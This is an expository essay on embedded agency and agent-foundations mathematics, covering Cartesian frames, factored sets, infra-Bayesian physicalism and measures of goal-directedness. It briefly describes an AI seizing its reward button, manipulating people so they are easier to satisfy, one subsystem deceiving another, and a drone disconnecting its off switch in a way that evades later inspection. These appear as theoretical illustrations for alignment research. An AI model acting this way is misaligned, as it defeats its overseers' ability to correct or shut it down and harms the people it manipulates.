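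An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the \$10 by default, but takes the \$5 if it can prove the statement "if the agent takes the \$5, it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets nothing". If such a proof existed, the agent would take the \$5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the \$10, and in logic an if-then statement with a false premise is true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.

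The puzzle matters because it shows that the usual definition of a good choice assumes that someone outside the problem has already separated the agent from its environment. Nobody expects a real machine to lose \$5 this way, and people make the choice easily.

Emmy also cannot hold a full model of her world, because it would have to include her and the model itself. The drone that gave a highway zero probability could have carried a better map, but an embedded agent can't include a complete description of the true world among its hypotheses. Most guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Without that assumption, the agent is still guaranteed to predict almost as well as any hypothesis it considers. If it gave a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1024, its total prediction loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits. But its probabilities may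 swing back and forth forever, and its conclusions about hidden causes may be wrong. Sometimes no accurate model exists, as when a mapmaker draws the route of an unfinished road and the builders check the map so that they can build a different route.

The most direct repair to AIXI is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts observations, so that both count as events in one world. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers usually assumed that this fails but had not proved it. The paper analyses the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen the agent's actions, because it is hard to guarantee anything useful about them.

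An agent made of ordinary matter can be modified, by others or by itself. If it builds a smarter successor, it wants the successor to keep its goals, though it can't predict what the successor will do. If programmers reward a machine by pressing a button, a capable enough machine gets the most reward by seizing the button. One remedy is for the machine to score its plans with its current utility function, so that a plan to rewrite that function usually scores badly. But somebody still has to specify the function, and if the machine learns it from people, it may change them so that they are easier to satisfy, for instance with a drug that makes them want only the drug.

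The parts of an agent can also work against each other. If one subsystem forms beliefs and another acts to make those beliefs report success, the acting subsystem can succeed by deceiving the other once it becomes much stronger. Conflict can also arise when an agent building a house creates a subsystem that cares only about the stairs. Designers might avoid both problems by careful planning, but they have less control when they search a large space of programs for one that performs well, because the selected program may pursue a goal that only happened to match theirs during testing.

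### The boundary as a table

Cartesian frames treat the boundary as one way among many of dividing up the world. As Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define it in *Cartesian Frames*, a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple

$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W,$$

where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ the set of the environment's options, and $a\cdot e$ the world that results from the pair. The definition mentions no sensors, motors, time or goals.

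Here is a frame for the drone and its off switch:

| | Operator presses | Operator does not press |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay connected** | $w_1$: the drone shuts down | $w_2$: it delivers, with the switch working |
| **Disconnect** | $w_3$: it delivers despite the press | $w_4$: it delivers, with the switch dead |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a post by Garrabrant, shows how to determine an agent's powers from such a table. A property of the world is a set $S$ of worlds. The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row contains only worlds in $S$, and *prevent* $S$ if some row contains no worlds in $S$. It *controls* $S$ if it can do both.

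The drone can ensure that it delivers by disconnecting its off switch, but it can't prevent delivery, because the operator may not press the switch. For the same reason, it can prevent its own shutdown but not ensure it. It controls only whether the switch works, because it can both ensure and prevent that.

An agent *observes* $S$ if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ when $S$ holds and the same result as $a_1$ when it does not. This drone can't observe whether the operator presses, because its table has no row for "stay connected if the operator presses, otherwise disconnect". If it could read the signal a moment before the switch took effect, the table would gain that row and its opposite, "disconnect only if the operator presses". The second should worry the operator more, because the receiver stays intact on every flight without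 a press, so an inspection after such a flight would find nothing wrong.

No agent can both observe and control the same property, provided the environment has at least one option. If an agent controls $S$, then in any column one option $a_0$ gives a world inside $S$ and another, $a_1$, gives a world outside it. Observing $S$ would require an option that copies $a_1$ when $S$ holds and $a_0$ when it does not. In that column, this option would give a world outside $S$ if it gave one inside, and vice versa, which is a contradiction. So the drone can't make its choice depend on whether it disconnects. Defining an observation as something a choice can depend on has the odd consequence that an all-powerful agent observes nothing and a helpless bystander observes everything.

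Swapping rows and columns gives the operator's view. The operator can prevent a shutdown by not pressing, but can't ensure one while the drone can disconnect. If engineers seal the receiver, which deletes the second row, the operator controls shutdown. Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent that has given up options as a subagent of the agent it was before. Relations like this one are defined using *morphisms*. A morphism from $(A,E,\cdot)$ to $(B,F,\star)$ is a pair of functions $g:A\to B$ and $h:F\to E$ with $a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$ for every $a$ and $f$. There is a morphism from the sealed drone to the original that maps "stay connected" to itself, but there is none from the original to the sealed drone, because the sealed drone cannot produce $w_3$ or $w_4$.

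The same swap turns the environment into the agent, so a frame can describe the options of the weather as readily as those of a drone. The limitation is that an engineer can use a frame to work out what a system could do only after somebody has decided what the system is.

### Finding the boundary in data

Finite factored sets address part of that gap. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) offers them as an alternative to Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which arrows connect variables. A factorization of a set is a collection of ways to sort its elements into groups such that, for any choice of one group from each sorting, exactly one element belongs to all the chosen groups. The drone's four worlds factor into the receiver's state and the operator's act.

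The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The receiver's history contains only the receiver factor, while the shutdown's history contains both factors. One variable comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's, so the receiver's state precedes the shutdown, even though the model doesn't specify times. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories share no factor. Garrabrant proves that variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution on the factored set, and that the same holds for the conditional versions of orthogonality and independence. Patterns of independence in data are therefore evidence about the factors, and so about the order of variables in time.

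The four worlds can also be sorted a third way, by whether the operator's press and the receiver's disconnection occur together (both or neither) or one occurs without the other. Any two of the three sortings factor the set. Suppose the operator presses on 10% of flights, whatever the receiver's state, and the drone disconnects the receiver on 20%. Both or neither then occur on 90% of flights with a connected receiver and 10% of flights with a disconnected one, so the third sorting is not independent of the receiver's state. The data favour the factorization into the drone's choice and the operator's, but they do not show that either factor is a choice, since two weighted coins would produce the same pattern.

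A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary of a different sort, and it is central to the theory behind active inference. Divide a system's variables into internal states $\mu$, external states $\eta$ and blanket states $b$. The last group is a Markov blanket if

$$p(\mu,\eta\mid b)=p(\mu\mid b)\,p(\eta\mid b),$$

so that anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. For the drone, the blanket is roughly its sensors and rotors, with its memory on one side and the weather on the other.

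The pizza it carries shows that a Markov blanket around states that track the outside is not enough for agency. Suppose the air is cold on half of all days, the box matches the air 90% of the time, and the pizza matches the box 80% of the time, whatever the air is doing. Given a cold box, the pizza is cold with probability 0.8 on both cold and warm days, so the box is a Markov blanket. The pizza also carries information about the weather, since it is cold on 74% of cold days and 26% of warm ones. It therefore meets both conditions, but it is not an agent and has no beliefs about the weather.

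Defenders of the theory can accept this. They present it as a way to model anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as if its internal states were making inferences. That position is consistent, but it means that having a blanket no longer shows that something is an agent. The drone can also fail the test while remaining an agent. When a technician installs a new program, the outside world changes the drone's memory without passing through its sensors or rotors. One can add the programming port to the blanket, but a lightning strike could still change the memory without passing through the port.

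### Hypotheses about computations

Kosoy's approach removes the agent's viewpoint from its hypotheses. Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel as infra-Bayesian physicalism and has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism.

AIXI judges hypotheses by how simply they predict its own sensor data, and *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes two resulting problems. First, the true hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and "bridge rules", which locate the agent's camera in the universe and translate particles into pixels. These rules probably take more bits to state than the laws. Adding "when every pixel goes black, physics changes" to such a hypothesis takes only a few more bits, so an agent like AIXI takes seriously the idea that putting a towel over its camera might change the laws of physics. Second, the agent takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count the theory of evolution's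 explanation of why agents exist as evidence for the theory.

The alternative is to state hypotheses about which computations the universe runs. Let $\Gamma$ be a finite set whose elements each assign a result to every computation of interest. In a toy version, the only computations are the drone's program given an image of a yard and the same program given an image of a road, and each outputs "drop" or "back". $\Gamma$ then has four elements:

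$$(\text{drop},\text{drop}),\ (\text{drop},\text{back}),\ (\text{back},\text{drop}),\ (\text{back},\text{back}).$$

A physical history is compatible with some subset $\alpha$ of these. If $\alpha$ contains just the first two, its elements agree on the response to the yard but disagree on the response to the road, so the universe has run the program on the yard image but not on the road image. "The drone sees a yard" is then a statement about the universe that doesn't mention a privileged observer.

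A hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs $(\gamma,\alpha)$, where $\gamma$ gives the true results. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one. The true results must be compatible with the physical history, so $\gamma$ must belong to $\alpha$. The hypothesis must also leave uncertain any result that nothing in the universe computes. If it allows the pair with $\gamma=(\text{drop},\text{drop})$ and the $\alpha$ above, it must also allow $\gamma=(\text{drop},\text{back})$ with that $\alpha$. The bridge transform is a function that takes joint beliefs about computations and physics and determines which computations run.

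Kosoy explains that the transform degenerates with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, which each use a single probability distribution, and implies that more or less every program is always running. Asking whether the universe runs a program only makes sense for an agent that is uncertain of the program's result in a way no single probability captures. Sets of distributions, which are closely related to credal sets, express that uncertainty.

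The agent's loss (the negative of its utility) depends on $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ rather than on observations. It can therefore cover people the agent never sees. It also makes it possible to compare the goals of agents with different sensors, which one of Kosoy's alignment protocols relies on. This approach rests on the philosophical assumption that what exists and what matters depend on which computations run. Someone who doubts that a person is a computation has little reason to trust an agent that can value only computations.

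### The monotonicity problem

The original version also imposed a strange constraint on values: running more computations could never make things worse. Take an agent that cares only about its own experience of a red room and a green room. Writing $L$ for its loss, monotonicity requires

$$L(\text{neither})\ \ge\ L(\text{red}),\,L(\text{green})\ \ge\ L(\text{both}).$$

Under this constraint, death is the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of itself never makes an outcome worse. For any agent that obeys the constraint, no outcome is worse than the destruction of the universe.

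The constraint came from the bridge transform, which always left open the possibility that every computation was running. Kosoy's agents guard against the worst case their hypotheses allow. If running a computation could be bad, the worst case would include it whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to try to prevent it.

A reader objected that people easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the framework could model humans. Kosoy answered "I don't know", then listed possibilities ranging from boring to weird. In a later review of the post, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and wrote that every known solution requires accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

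Kosoy has since found a way to drop the constraint, and Ogren (2025) presents the mathematics in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. A "conservative" bridge transform starts from the cases in which as few computations run as the beliefs about physics allow. Hypotheses can now imply that a program is not running, so an agent can prefer a world without a particular computation, such as one that amounts to torture. An agent with several copies also no longer has to care only about the copy that is best off.

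The new transform is awkward in its own way, because narrowing a hypothesis can add possibilities to the result. An agent that begins with no idea how computation and physics are connected ends up confident that they are not connected. That seems a much less serious problem than the rule that no fate can be worse than death. According to Ogren, the larger gap is that nobody has yet proved regret bounds for physicalist agents, so there is no guarantee that one would learn what it needs to know. The formal guarantees will also need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, so lightning is still a problem for Emmy even though she can now appear in her own hypotheses.

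### Agents made of agents

An agent's boundary may enclose other agents. A company contains departments, which contain people, and attributing goals can help predict behaviour at each level. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that alignment theory lacks a good mathematical account of such systems. Kulveit counts a collection as an agent when treating it as one helps predict what it does, a criterion borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A corporation usually meets this criterion, but a crowd in a shopping mall usually does not.

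Kulveit wants a formalism in which the whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The formalism should describe real conflicts, such as when a whole gains agency at its members' expense. It should also represent goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

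Cartesian frames meet the first demand. Combining the drone and its operator into one agent gives another frame, in which the agent's options are the four cells of the table. Together, the drone and operator can ensure a shutdown, which neither can do alone. Garrabrant and colleagues hope to use such combinations to ask whether the members of a group share its values. However, a frame contains no values, so it can show that the pair could shut the drone down but not whether either of them wants to. Kulveit makes the same criticism, that frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals, and finds active inference more promising because it expresses everything as roughly one type, belief.

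The gap also matters within a single AI system. Training may leave a model with one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and the model may then help prepare the data for its own further training. Kulveit would like a way to specify how such parts may change one another, and even what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts.

One commenter suggested that the important question might simply be whether the agents at the top are aligned. The commenter also worried that the field relies too heavily on mathematics, since people who study economies or minds combine many partial tools. Kulveit replied that the top level need not be the powerful one. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is an agent made of students, but it has little power. Kulveit defended the mathematics by arguing that a formal specification of how values may change would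 hold up better as the systems it governs become more intelligent. So far, Kulveit has described what the formalism should do but has not supplied one.

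## Measuring agency and inferring goals from behaviour

Kulveit counts a company as an agent if treating it as one helps predict what it does. This test comes from what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Several theorists have tried to turn the test into a numerical measure, which an engineer could use to judge from a system's behaviour whether it has goals, before trying to work out which ones. The immediate problem is that every system's behaviour fits some goal perfectly.

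Take any policy $\pi$ that does not act at random, and define

$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if every action in }h\text{ is the one }\pi\text{ prescribes,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ gives a utility of 1 whatever happens in the world, so $\pi$ is optimal for $U_\pi$ under every world-model. This is why the drone that falls out of the sky counts as an ideal agent. The utility theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it takes the agent's preferences over all lotteries as given, and an observer sees only what the agent does. A useful measure has to exclude $U_\pi$, either by giving complicated goals less weight or by forbidding goals that refer to the agent's own actions.

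### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give less weight to complicated goals. They compare describing a system as a "device", by listing its output for each input, with describing it as an "agent", by naming a goal and working out which actions would serve it. A stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. The Go program AlphaGo has a network that picks moves without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device takes a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but describing it as an agent only requires the goal of winning at Go. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

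The observer gives the two kinds of description equal prior probability and applies Bayes's rule. If $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents on the observer's list, and $M_d$ is the same average over devices, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{history})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about $3\times10^{14}$ different rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

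Suppose there is only one balloon, and the triangle takes ten steps straight towards it across empty cells. The agent description, averaged over all error rates, gives those steps a probability of 1/11. The device description, averaged over all the habits a device might have in that situation, gives them 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.96. If the triangle instead takes ten steps directly away from the balloon, the device description still gives the steps a probability of 1/286, but the agent description gives them only about 1/650,000, and the probability of agency falls to 0.0004. The triangle may still be an agent fleeing from the balloon, since the observer's list of goals did not include fleeing.

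In the general version, the list contains every goal a computer program can express, and each goal or device gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$ that AIXI gives to a program of $\ell$ bits. This weighting keeps $U_\pi$ from favouring the agent description, because stating that goal means spelling out the whole policy, which takes about as many bits as describing the device.

Unfortunately, the list of devices now also contains every program, including "work out the best move for this goal, then make it". That program is longer than the goal itself by only a fixed amount, the length of the planner. The agent description can therefore never be favoured by more than a fixed factor, however purposeful the system looks. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time, so that a device containing a planner gets a lower weight. But the agent description's planning is not penalised,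 so now everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising goals more heavily, for instance with a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$. The theory does not determine how heavy this penalty should be. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's lists and weights, which fits the word "relative" in the paper's subtitle.

### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) restricts what the goal may refer to. The observer picks target variables in the world, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese. A policy is goal-directed towards those variables to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to maximize a utility function of these variables" predicts its actions better than chance.

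To make predictions from a goal, the observer also needs to allow for incompetent agents. For each level of success that an agent could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. When there is a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s]},$$

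where $\beta$ measures competence. The *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy $\pi$ is the best score that any of them achieves as a predictor of $\pi$, compared with guessing uniformly among the $|D|$ available actions:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log\pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1{|D|}\right].$$

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse knows which side the cheese is on and moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor also gives this a probability of 80%, which corresponds to $\beta=\log2$. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2\approx-0.50$. A predictor that gives each direction a probability of 50% averages $\log0.5\approx-0.69$, and the difference is 0.19.

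| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best $\beta$ | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

The score measures evidence. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 runs out of 20, the evidence totals 20 × 0.19, and those runs are about 47 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under coin-tossing. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since neither behaviour is likely to occur by chance. The fleeing triangle would also score high on this measure. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best $\beta$ halves. A system always scores zero for variables it cannot affect.

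$U_\pi$ causes no problem as long as the target variables exclude the system's own actions. If they include those actions, every policy that does not act at random gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative.

They tested the measure on a small grid where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then widened the goal from one square to as many as four, giving the agent an optimal policy each time. Its score for the true goal fell, because many policies reach an easy goal without aiming at it. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The optimal policy walks to the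 nearest goal square, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only that square, and the best-fitting utility function therefore didn't match the agent's true goal.

A high MEG score also does not show whether an agent values a variable for its own sake or as a means to something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. This helps with monitoring, because an agent's plans for next week must already show in how it influences tomorrow.

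### Subtracting the goal from the policy

Kosoy's *Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure*, or ADAM, does not need anyone to choose target variables. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines it using Kolmogorov complexity: $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $x$. The agency of a policy $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\ \text{at least as good as}\ \pi}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big).$$

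Here $U$ is a candidate utility function, $M$ is a programming language that fixes a prior over environments, as in AIXI, and "at least as good" means as judged by $U$ and that prior. The first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that does the job as well as $\pi$, and the second is the complexity of describing the job. On this account, a system is an agent if its goal is simple but no simple policy could achieve it as well as the system does.

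Suppose the rules of Go and a suitable prior take 1,000 bits to state, and no policy shorter than a million bits plays as well as a certain Go program. The program scores at least 999,000. A drone that does nothing has a very short policy, and $g(\pi)$ can't exceed $K(\pi)$ by more than a constant, so its score is close to zero. A million-bit list of random moves should also score close to zero. Some short policy will presumably do as well as the list at any simple goal. The list is the best policy for the contrived goal $U_\pi$, but that goal takes a million bits to state, which cancels the gain. AIXI scores infinity because no program can match it.

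Legg and Hutter's older measure rates a policy's intelligence by the reward it would earn on average across all computable environments, taking the reward as given. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that this rating is "entirely subjective", because it depends on the programming language that defines which environments count as simple. Changing the language in which ADAM measures complexity changes the score by at most a constant.

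However, the measure fails in the Go example because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A very short program can play perfect Go by searching every possible line of play, though it would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. This program counts as the "simplest policy that does as well", so the Go player's score drops sharply. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* made the general objection that explicit optimization is a simple algorithm, so a policy can pursue a goal extremely well and still score very low. Kosoy accepted this, called the present version a toy model, and expects a realistic one to use a complexity measure that takes running time into account. Orseau and colleagues met the same difficulty, and both remedies need a theory of how much computation an agent can perform.

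### An objective measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no repair will make goal-directedness objective. Some of their criticisms of MEG are stronger than others.

Some objections concern cases where the mouse's behaviour makes no difference to the outcome, such as when the grid contains no cheese or the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. MEG is zero in both cases, provided the model records only the outcome, although wandering at random might seem to count as pursuing cheese because it is as good a strategy as any. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. That seems to misread the score. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence does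 not show a lack of goals. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse likes cheese, so zero is the right score.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not settle for cheese it can't eat until tomorrow. In the cliff grid experiment, a narrow goal fitted the agent's behaviour as well as the broad goal it really had. The observer can tell two such goals apart only by finding a situation where they would lead to different actions, and there are always other goals that would lead to the same actions in every situation tried so far.

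Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop. The methods for resolving the loop need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can avoid this by treating the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment. The score then holds only when the second mouse follows that policy, which is a serious restriction if the second mouse is also learning.

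They argue that looking inside the system does not settle the question either, since different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside in general, because the classifier read raw weights rather than the activity of a running network. The persona experiments on language models did find a direction in a model's activity that both predicted its choices and changed them.

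Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework. The people who devised the measures largely agree. Orseau and colleagues define agency relative to an observer, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG is "highly dependent" on the choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may still be useful when their users state the assumptions. Velocity is also relative to a frame of reference, and engineers measure it easily once they agree on a frame. In alignment, though, choosing the frame is much of the problem, because a system pursuing something that the chosen variables leave out will get a low score, which would be falsely reassuring.

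Some researchers would rather run AI systems in realistic multi-agent simulations and observe how goal-directed behaviour arises, without first defining anyone's goals. They concede that people will keep finding new uses for AI, so current simulations may not represent future deployments. Observers must also still decide which patterns of behaviour are worrying.

### One behaviour, many goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard way to infer the goal of a system already judged to be an agent. It looks for the reward function under which the observed behaviour makes sense, which requires an assumption about how rational the agent is. Each row of this table gives an explanation for a drone lowering a parcel onto a highway.

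| Goal | How the drone gets from its goal to its actions |
|---|---|
| Parcel in the yard | Plans well, using a map that marks the highway as the yard |
| Parcel on the highway | Plans well, using an accurate map |
| Parcel anywhere but the highway | Has an accurate map and always picks the worst action for its goal |
| Making exactly these movements | Makes whichever movement it values most at each moment |
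| None | Makes these movements whatever its goal is |

The same behaviour fits several different pairs of beliefs and goals, a problem called *unidentifiability*. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the contents of the right-hand column a *planner*, meaning everything that turns a goal into behaviour, including false beliefs and biases. For any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone does not rule out any goal. This is true even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more data doesn't help.

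The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not work either. Let $(p,R)$ be the true planner and reward. Running $p$ on $R$ produces the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more bits than describing the pair. But once we have the policy, it takes only a few more bits to write down one of the absurd pairs, such as a planner that ignores its reward and follows the policy anyway. Putting the two steps together,

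$$K(\text{absurd pair})\ \le\ K(\pi)+c\ \le\ K(p,R)+c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants that don't depend on the policy. The absurd explanation is never much longer than the true one. It may well be shorter, since the true pair contains something the behaviour does not, namely which of a person's habits are mistakes and which are preferences. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the third row of the table, also adds only a few bits.

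It is a theorem that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any other pair. The further claim that the true pair is not the simplest is open to doubt. One could split physics in the same way into laws and initial conditions, and build absurd splits that put all the information into one half, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. But physicists can hope that with enough data the simplest split will be the correct one. It is hard to see why that should hold for people, whose biases and preferences come from the same evolutionary history and are tangled together.

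### A reply from simplicity

Kosoy argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that behaviour can reveal a goal. The proposal is to take the utility function that achieves the maximum in ADAM. For simplicity, suppose we know the agent's prior. The score of a candidate $U$ is then

$$\min_{\pi'\ \text{at least as good as}\ \pi}K(\pi')-K(U).$$

Armstrong and Mindermann add the complexity of the goal to that of the planner, whereas Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the goal from that of the policy it explains. With the Go numbers, and setting aside the problem of running time, the sensible explanation has a 1,000-bit goal and a planner of about 999,000 bits, while the contrived one has a million-bit goal and a planner of almost nothing. The two have the same total length, but Kosoy's score is 999,000 for the goal of winning and about zero for the contrived goal. Explanations that give the Go program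 no goal, or the goal of losing, score zero or below, because every policy, including some very short ones, then does at least as well as the program's own.

The reply works, but only by assuming that an agent pursues its goal well. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer has to bring in some assumption of this kind from outside. Assuming competence is reasonable for a Go champion. But if a person sincerely wants to save money and never does, a very simple policy might serve that goal as well as their actual behaviour does, so the goal of saving would score badly. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, the difference between the complexity of behaviour and that of a goal. It adds that there may be no utility function for human choices that is much simpler than the choices themselves. In that case people would score low, and the method would reveal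 little about what they want.

Even for a perfect agent, it isn't clear that behaviour determines a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI behaves identically for two computable utility functions, the two are *locally equivalent*, meaning that every complete history has a neighbourhood in which $U_1=\alpha U_2+\beta$ for some constants with $\alpha>0$. The utility theorem also allows this rescaling, but with the same constants for all outcomes.

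As stated, the conjecture is false. A reader asked whether changing the value of some bizarre Go position from −1 to −1.01 would affect the winning strategy, and Kosoy saw that this leads to a counterexample. Suppose the optimal policy never takes a certain action, and $U_2$ equals $U_1$ except that it is zero in every history after that action. The policy is still optimal, but the two functions can differ in any way on the histories the agent avoids.

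The conjecture still has a counterexample if utility is restricted to depend only on observations. Suppose an agent wants a light to stay green, and let $k$ be the number of steps before it first turns red. The utilities $1-2^{-k}$ and $1-3^{-k}$ both increase the longer the light stays green, so under a suitable prior they lead to the same policy. They are not locally equivalent, because matching them at a given $k$ requires $\alpha=(3/2)^k$, which changes with $k$. The policy in this example is very simple, so the conjecture might still hold for policies with a high agency score.

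Another repair would be to claim uniqueness only for histories that the agent's policy can produce. Kosoy worries that this may not be enough for *superimitation*, in which a machine infers a person's goal and pursues it better than the person could. A machine with more options than the person would reach situations the person never reaches, and the inferred utility function could be wrong in those situations while still fitting everything the person did.

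### Reading off beliefs when the goal is known

If beliefs and goals can't both be inferred from behaviour, an observer can assume one and infer the other. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assume the goal. Their theorem, as Levine presents it, concerns agents that still do well when someone interferes with their environment. A thermostat doesn't, because if we wire its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the air conditioner runs harder as the room gets colder. An agent that kept the room comfortable after any such rewiring would have to track what causes what.

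Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable decides which treatment works and the agent's known goal is to cure the patient. Suppose that treatment A works only when the variable is 0, and then cures a fraction $a$ of patients, while B works only when it is 1, and then cures a fraction $b$. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability $\alpha$ and tells the agent so. At low $\alpha$ the agent chooses A. As $\alpha$ rises, it switches to B at the point $\alpha^*$ where the two look equally good:

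$$(1-\alpha^*)\,a=\alpha^*\,b.$$

If the agent switches at 0.6, then $a/b=1.5$, so it is acting as if A were one and a half times as effective in A's cases as B is in B's. We can infer this without asking the agent what it believes or looking inside it. A single switch gives only this ratio, but other interventions give further equations.

Richens and Everitt prove that repeating this trick recovers the whole causal model. The experimenter may set a variable to a constant, flip it, or hide it from the agent, and each time the agent responds with a policy. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such intervention, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that bears on its utility. When $\delta$ is zero, the policies determine exactly which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. When $\delta$ is small, the error grows in proportion to it. The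 theorem holds for almost all environments of the kind it covers, except for coincidences such as exact ties.

Its conditions are demanding. The observer must know the utility function and the agent's exact policy under each intervention, and the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine which choice is best. The last condition excludes most of the behaviour that makes agents interesting, such as following a plan in which one step changes the options at the next.

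In a follow-up on planning, Richens, Everitt and David Abel consider an agent that can handle a large family of multi-step goals. They show how to extract from its policy the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error in each probability is of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the goals chain $n$ sub-goals together, even for agents that fail more often than they succeed.

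A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a drone will make $n$ attempts to open a gate, and can aim either for the gate to open at most $k$ times or for it to open more than $k$ times. If the drone has learned that the gate opens on 70% of attempts, its choice will change when $k$ is near $0.7n$, which reveals the probability. But the number of openings varies randomly by an amount of order $\sqrt n$. When $k$ is within that distance of the average, both choices are about equally good, so a competent drone may pick either. Dividing by $n$ gives an uncertainty in the inferred probability of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.05 for 100 attempts and 0.02 for 400.

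When the authors describe such agents as containing a world-model, they mean that an observer who knows the agent's policy can calculate one. Levine stresses that the first theorem does not establish how the model is represented inside the agent, or whether it is represented there at all. The same is true of the second theorem, which also uses only the policy. An enormous lookup table with the right entries would satisfy both theorems, but an engineer who examined it would find no explicit world-model to inspect or correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also finds theoretical limits to what observation can reveal about how an AI makes decisions, and cites them as a reason to design or infer world-models explicitly.

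### Reading off goals when the beliefs are known

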